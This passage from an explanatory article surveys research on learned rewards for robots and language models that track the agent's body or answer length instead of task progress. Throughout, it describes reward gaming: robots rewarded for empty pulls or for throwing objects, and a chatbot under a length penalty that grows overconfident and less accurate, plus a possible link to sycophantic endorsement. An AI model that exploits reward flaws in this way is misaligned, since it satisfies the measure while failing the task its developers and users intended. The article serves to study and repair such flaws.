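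Li and colleagues gave a real robot arm 20 demonstrations per task and used the encoder to choose which steps the arm should imitate most closely. The arm succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 20 for the best alternative encoder and 16 for R3M.

### Keeping the hand as a dot

A year earlier, *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (Chang, Prakash and Gupta, 2023) had split each frame into an image of the agent and an image of the environment. Its model rebuilds the scene behind the hand from three earlier frames, which may show what the hand now covers. The researchers trained the model to fill in hand-shaped patches they had cut out of videos. They reduced the image of the agent to a green dot at the highest point of the hand or gripper.

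Chang and colleagues trained reward models on about a thousand clips of people opening drawers, cupboards and fridges. The models learned to predict how far through a clip a single image came. The team then tested them on 25 recordings of a hand-held gripping tool doing the same tasks. The rank correlation between the predicted reward and the order of the frames was 0.558 with the original images, 0.605 with the hand removed, and 0.614 with the hand removed and the dot added.

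Removing the hand accounts for most of the gain, and the extra 0.009 from the dot is too small to mean much with 25 recordings. The dot mattered more on a real robot, which had to choose how far to reach before closing its gripper and pulling back. The reward with the dot produced a better drawer-opening policy than either alternative.

However, the dot is a feature of the agent. If the hand pulled without opening the drawer, the dot would still travel to the handle and back as it does in a success. The 25 recordings were demonstrations, in which the hand's approach coincides with progress, so they can't show how much the dot would add to the reward when the drawer stays shut.

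Rebuilding the background took 13.6 seconds per image, far too slow to reward a robot as it moves. The rebuilt pixels are also guesses, and they cover the part of the picture that matters most. *DexStitch* (2026), which turns videos of people into training data for robot policies, notes that inpainting changes the area where the hand met the object, so it copies the object's pixels from the original frame. *Phantom* (2025) erases the human arm and draws a robot in its place. On a sweeping task, its policies succeeded 84% of the time with high-quality inpainting and 76% with a crude method that left visible marks. This shows that rough inpainting can be good enough for imitation learning, but not that it would be good enough for a reward.

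### The same robot, with and without its arm

In August 2026, a more direct test avoided the mismatch between human and robot bodies. Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, learned rewards from demonstrations by the same simulated robot that they later trained. They describe each frame as a graph whose nodes are objects and whose links are the distances between them. When the model combines the nodes into one description of the scene, object i gets the weight

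$$w_i = \big(1 + \text{moved}_i\big)\big(1 - \text{robot}_i\big)$$

where each term in words is 1 if it applies and 0 if not. An object that has moved therefore counts double, and the robot doesn't count at all. The main part of the reward is the negative distance between this description and the descriptions of finished tasks.

The task was to put shoes in a box. How well the reward separates good attempts from bad ones was measured by dividing the average total reward of successes by that of failures. The rewards are negative, so a lower ratio is better.

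| | Robot included | Robot removed |
|---|---|---|
| Protopapa and colleagues | 0.760 | 0.629 |
| GraphIRL, an older object-based reward | 0.794 | 0.877 |

Removing the robot improved the newer reward but worsened GraphIRL. Both had evidently been using the robot's position, which was useful to GraphIRL. GraphIRL doesn't give extra weight to objects that have moved, so the robot may have been its best clue to how far the task had progressed. Removing the robot also made the newer reward more robust to position errors. With random errors of about a centimetre, its ratio was 0.583 without the robot and 0.985 with it.

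Protopapa and colleagues did not train policies on the versions that included the robot, so the effect on behaviour is unknown. The simulator also supplied every object's position, so an arm blocking the camera's view was not a problem for the reward model.

Switching from the agent to the object can improve results even when the reward wasn't tracking the agent. In *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model* (2025), robots learned from AI-generated videos. They put a book on a shelf in 90% of trials when they learned to follow the book's motion, and in 30% when they learned to follow the hand's. Following the hand worked less well mainly because the generated videos often contained invented or inconsistent hands.

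### Limiting what the reward encodes about the body

Adversarial imitation allows a subtler repair, which leaves the agent in the picture but limits how much the classifier can retain about whose body it is. In Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, the classifier has two parts. The first compresses each image into a code z. The second uses four successive codes to estimate whether the behaviour is the expert's. Another network estimates the *mutual information* between the code and a label d, which records whether the image shows the expert's body and surroundings or the agent's:

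$$I(z; d) = H(d) - H(d \mid z)$$

H is uncertainty measured in bits, so I is how much the code reduces uncertainty about whose recording it is. If half the images come from each side, the maximum value of I is 1 bit.

The method keeps the information below 0.99 bits on recordings of the task, so that the classifier can't rely on the body alone, and below 0.001 bits on recordings in which both sides act at random. Neither side is attempting the task in the random recordings, so any difference between them is irrelevant to the task, as with TRAIL's early frames.

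A limit of zero on the task recordings would be too strict because it would exclude information about task completion, which the reward should use. The expert succeeds more often than the agent, so whether the task is complete partly indicates whose image it is. If the task is complete in all of the expert's images and in 20% of the agent's, a code that recorded only completion would carry 0.61 bits about whose image it was.

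The table gives results for a simulated arm that reaches for a target. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the expert. The middle column shows results for an older method, a fixed penalty that pushes the information towards zero.

| Difference between expert and agent | Two limits | Fixed penalty | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Body | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
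| Appearance of the scene | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

This experiment is cleaner than hiding people in cooking videos, because the last column gives results for the same network without the restriction. Changing only the body cut that network's score from 0.99 to 0.29, and the two limits recovered almost all of the loss.

The method did less well when movement itself was the goal. With a different body and scene, it scored 0.90 and 0.92 on pushing and striking an object, but only 0.75 and 0.71 on hopping and running. Cetin and Celiktutan suggest that locomotion has no final state to aim for, only a continuing series of actions, which a different body has to carry out differently.

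Their limits remove only what distinguishes the robot's body from the expert's, so if the robot's pull with an empty gripper resembles the expert's successful pull, the code can keep that resemblance. The method could repair a reward that depends on the gripper's colour, but it doesn't protect against failures in which the reward depends only on motion.

### What disappears with the arm

Some facts about the arm are part of the task. If the reward depended only on an object's height, for example, a robot could get it by throwing the object into the air. *GOTT* (2026), which trains robot hands, therefore rewards lifting only while the hand is gripping the object, and the reward stops increasing above five centimetres. In *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), removing the reward for moving the object along the right path made learning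 much slower, and removing the reward for contact made training unstable and lowered the success rate.

*DexMan* (2025) rewards a robot's fingers for approaching the points on an object that a person's hand touched, rather than for copying the hand's path. These contact points move with the object, so the reward still applies if the object starts somewhere else.

Safe posture is harder to recover. In Li and colleagues' cube-stacking task, the floating sphere succeeded in five of nine runs, but the robot arm failed in all nine when trying to follow the sphere's path, partly because of collisions. Unlike the arm, the sphere has no elbow that could hit objects. A reward that leaves out the arm could detect a bowl that the arm had hit, but not a near miss or a grip almost tight enough to crack a cup.

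One solution is to judge completion without using information about the robot's arm, and to handle requirements about the body with separate penalties that are smaller than the reward for success. If success earns 10 points and rough handling loses at most 3, even the roughest success earns 7, while a pull that doesn't move the object earns nothing, however smooth it is. A bonus for smoothness would be riskier, because the robot could earn it without moving the object.

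### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

People can also give feedback by changing the scene instead of the arm's movement. Ngui and colleagues proposed such scene edits in October 2026. The robot replays a fixed movement while the person moves objects until the movement becomes acceptable. The person does this in extended reality with a virtual robot, which can't break anything.

Each correction is a series of states from bad to acceptable, and the model learns a penalty φ that should fall over the series. Training uses a Bradley–Terry rule, which depends on the difference in φ between states, so if the person moves only the laptop, the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from a nearby cup all cancel. In the two-feature drawer model, this is like adding a pair with the same arm motion but different drawer positions.

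When only a laptop was on the table, every model eventually learned from arm corrections to avoid the laptop. In the harder case, with a cup beside the laptop, Ngui and colleagues moved the laptop before testing. The models that learned from arm corrections all still placed the penalty around the objects' old positions. Of the models that learned from edits, only the one they call relational succeeded, and its penalty moved with the laptop.

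The relational model scores each object o separately, using inputs r_o such as the object's type and the gripper's position relative to it, and then combines the scores:

$$\phi = \text{softplus}\Big(\tau \log \sum_{o} e^{g(r_o)/\tau}\Big)$$

Here g is a small network and τ is 0.5. The sum acts as a smooth maximum, so the object with the highest score largely determines the penalty. The softplus function keeps the result positive. Because the inputs are relative positions, moving the laptop left has the same effect on its score as moving the gripper right.

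This design helped, but the same model failed with arm corrections, so the edits must have supplied something that the design did not.

The evidence is still preliminary. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, used five random seeds per setting and did not test the method with users. The models received the positions and types of objects directly instead of camera images. Because the robot's movement stays fixed, edits can't teach it to move more slowly or hold its arm differently, so Ngui and colleagues present edits as an addition to arm corrections.

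### A length penalty and its side effects

In text, length looks like an easy feature to remove because a program can count it, but the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested in May 2026 did harm elsewhere. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and subtracted a penalty for each token:

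$$R_{\text{new}} = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. The experiments used penalties λ of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
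| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At λ = 8, the rise in confidence and the drop in factual accuracy are both statistically significant, although the accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 52%. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the repair worked.

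When a repair removes one feature from the reward, training pushes harder on features correlated with it, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. For example, a policy under a length penalty can gain twice by leaving out hedges, because the answer gets shorter and reward models tend to prefer confident answers.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the damage. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with lower accuracy accounting for 0.15 of the increase and higher confidence for only 0.04. The experiment did not measure whether the reward for confidence played a larger part in the trained answers, or whether the model refused more questions. It also covered only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts.

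Answer length is also linked to agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage endorsement, though sycophancy did not change significantly in the Llama runs.

### Why fixed answers can't reveal the outcome

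Lamparth and colleagues use a small example to prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show what a repair did. Each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, all measured on the same scale. The reward model adds the three, but only quality matters. The repair subtracts length. The three features are uncorrelated in the test answers, so the repair appears to work perfectly.

The policy's own answers may be different. Suppose its three features follow a normal distribution with correlation matrix Σ, and the reward gives them weights c. Under the reweighting formula, training moves their averages from zero to

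$$\beta\,\Sigma\,c$$

The repair changes c from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1), so average confidence changes by −β times the correlation between length and confidence, and average quality changes by −β times the correlation between length and quality. The table shows four starting policies at β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
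|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, the reward model and the repair are identical in every row, so any score calculated from those answers must be identical too, even if the testers know the true quality of each answer. The definition of substitution covers shifts in either direction. For confidence to rise, as in the Llama experiment, longer answers would have to be less confident on average.

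According to a second theorem, testers can distinguish these outcomes if they also measure the answers of policies optimised for the original and the repaired reward. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because changes in those answers define the outcomes. Testers still need a measure of true quality and a list of suspect features, and they can't rule out a shift to something that isn't on the list.

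Testers can estimate the result of full training without running it if the test answers come from the starting policy. They weight each answer by the exponential of its reward. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

Comparing rankings also doesn't detect a change in the scale of the rewards. If a repair halves every reward, the order of the answers stays the same, but the policy trains as if β had been halved.

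Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published repairs by using five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers. The first repair fits a curve to reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the reward. On a set of open-ended requests, this cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the choice is only among answers to the same prompt, and the average absolute correlation within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics, the accuracy of one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The second repair removes a direction associated with length from the model's activations. On the open-ended requests, it reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models and improved the chosen answers for four.

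None of the 30 published repairs in the survey came with enough evidence of success, though many may work. Five made true quality worse in at least one setting. Twelve improved the resulting policies, but their papers did not report changes in enough other features. The papers on the other 13 did not measure the quality of the resulting policies.

Fixed tests are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark correlated with how well the resulting policies performed, with rank correlations of 0.75 for selection and 0.61 for training.

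### Checking the task state directly

A sensor on the drawer's rail can tell whether the drawer is open without most of these repairs, because its reading doesn't depend on how the arm moves. In the wrong-drawer experiment, training on the simulator's measure raised wrong-object failures far less than training on Robometer did. For text tasks, a program can run a coding agent's tests, compare a database with the required result or check an answer against a key. Checking answers against a key also showed that the length penalty reduced accuracy.

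Knowing whether a task is complete doesn't necessarily help a robot learn to complete it. Protopapa and colleagues trained a separate policy for each step of putting shoes in a box. The table gives success rates under several rewards.

| Reward | Open the box | Place the first shoe | Place the second shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's completion bonus only | 99% | 75% | 0% |
| Hand-written reward based on the simulator's state | 100% | 80% | 80% |
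| Learned progress reward, no completion bonus | 86% | 3% | 0% |
| Learned progress reward and simulator's bonus | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Learned progress reward and learned bonus | 99% | 99% | 95% |

The agent received the completion bonus too rarely to learn the last step from it, and the learned progress reward was too imprecise for the agent to learn either placement. Combining the two rewards worked. The differences among the successful combinations are less certain, because each figure is an average of five runs and one failed run lowers it by 20 points.

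A progress reward can still track the arm, but potential shaping offers a way to make this harmless. Let Φ be the learned score for progress. At each step, the robot earns the change in Φ, and Φ counts as zero once the attempt ends. Over a whole attempt, these payments add up to

$$\sum_t \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

where s₀ is the starting state. The robot earns points for reaching towards the handle but gives them back at the end, so an empty pull gains nothing overall. The sensor alone determines which attempts come out ahead. Flaws in Φ can still slow learning or steer it towards a poor policy, since real training doesn't always find the best one.

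A direct check covers only what its designer thought to include. A drawer would pass the rail sensor's check even if the robot had opened it by ripping off the handle. An ordinary kitchen has no such sensors, so the check may have to be a learned, camera-based model, which brings back the problem of a reward that tracks the robot instead of the drawer.

For other tasks, no check can replace human judgement of whether a room is tidy enough for its owner, a poem is good or advice about a quarrel is sound. A forecast has a definite answer, but it may arrive years after training. Developers can still test the resulting policy on related questions that have answer keys, as Lamparth and colleagues did. A drop in accuracy suggests that a repair has done harm, but steady accuracy doesn't show that the advice or poems have improved.
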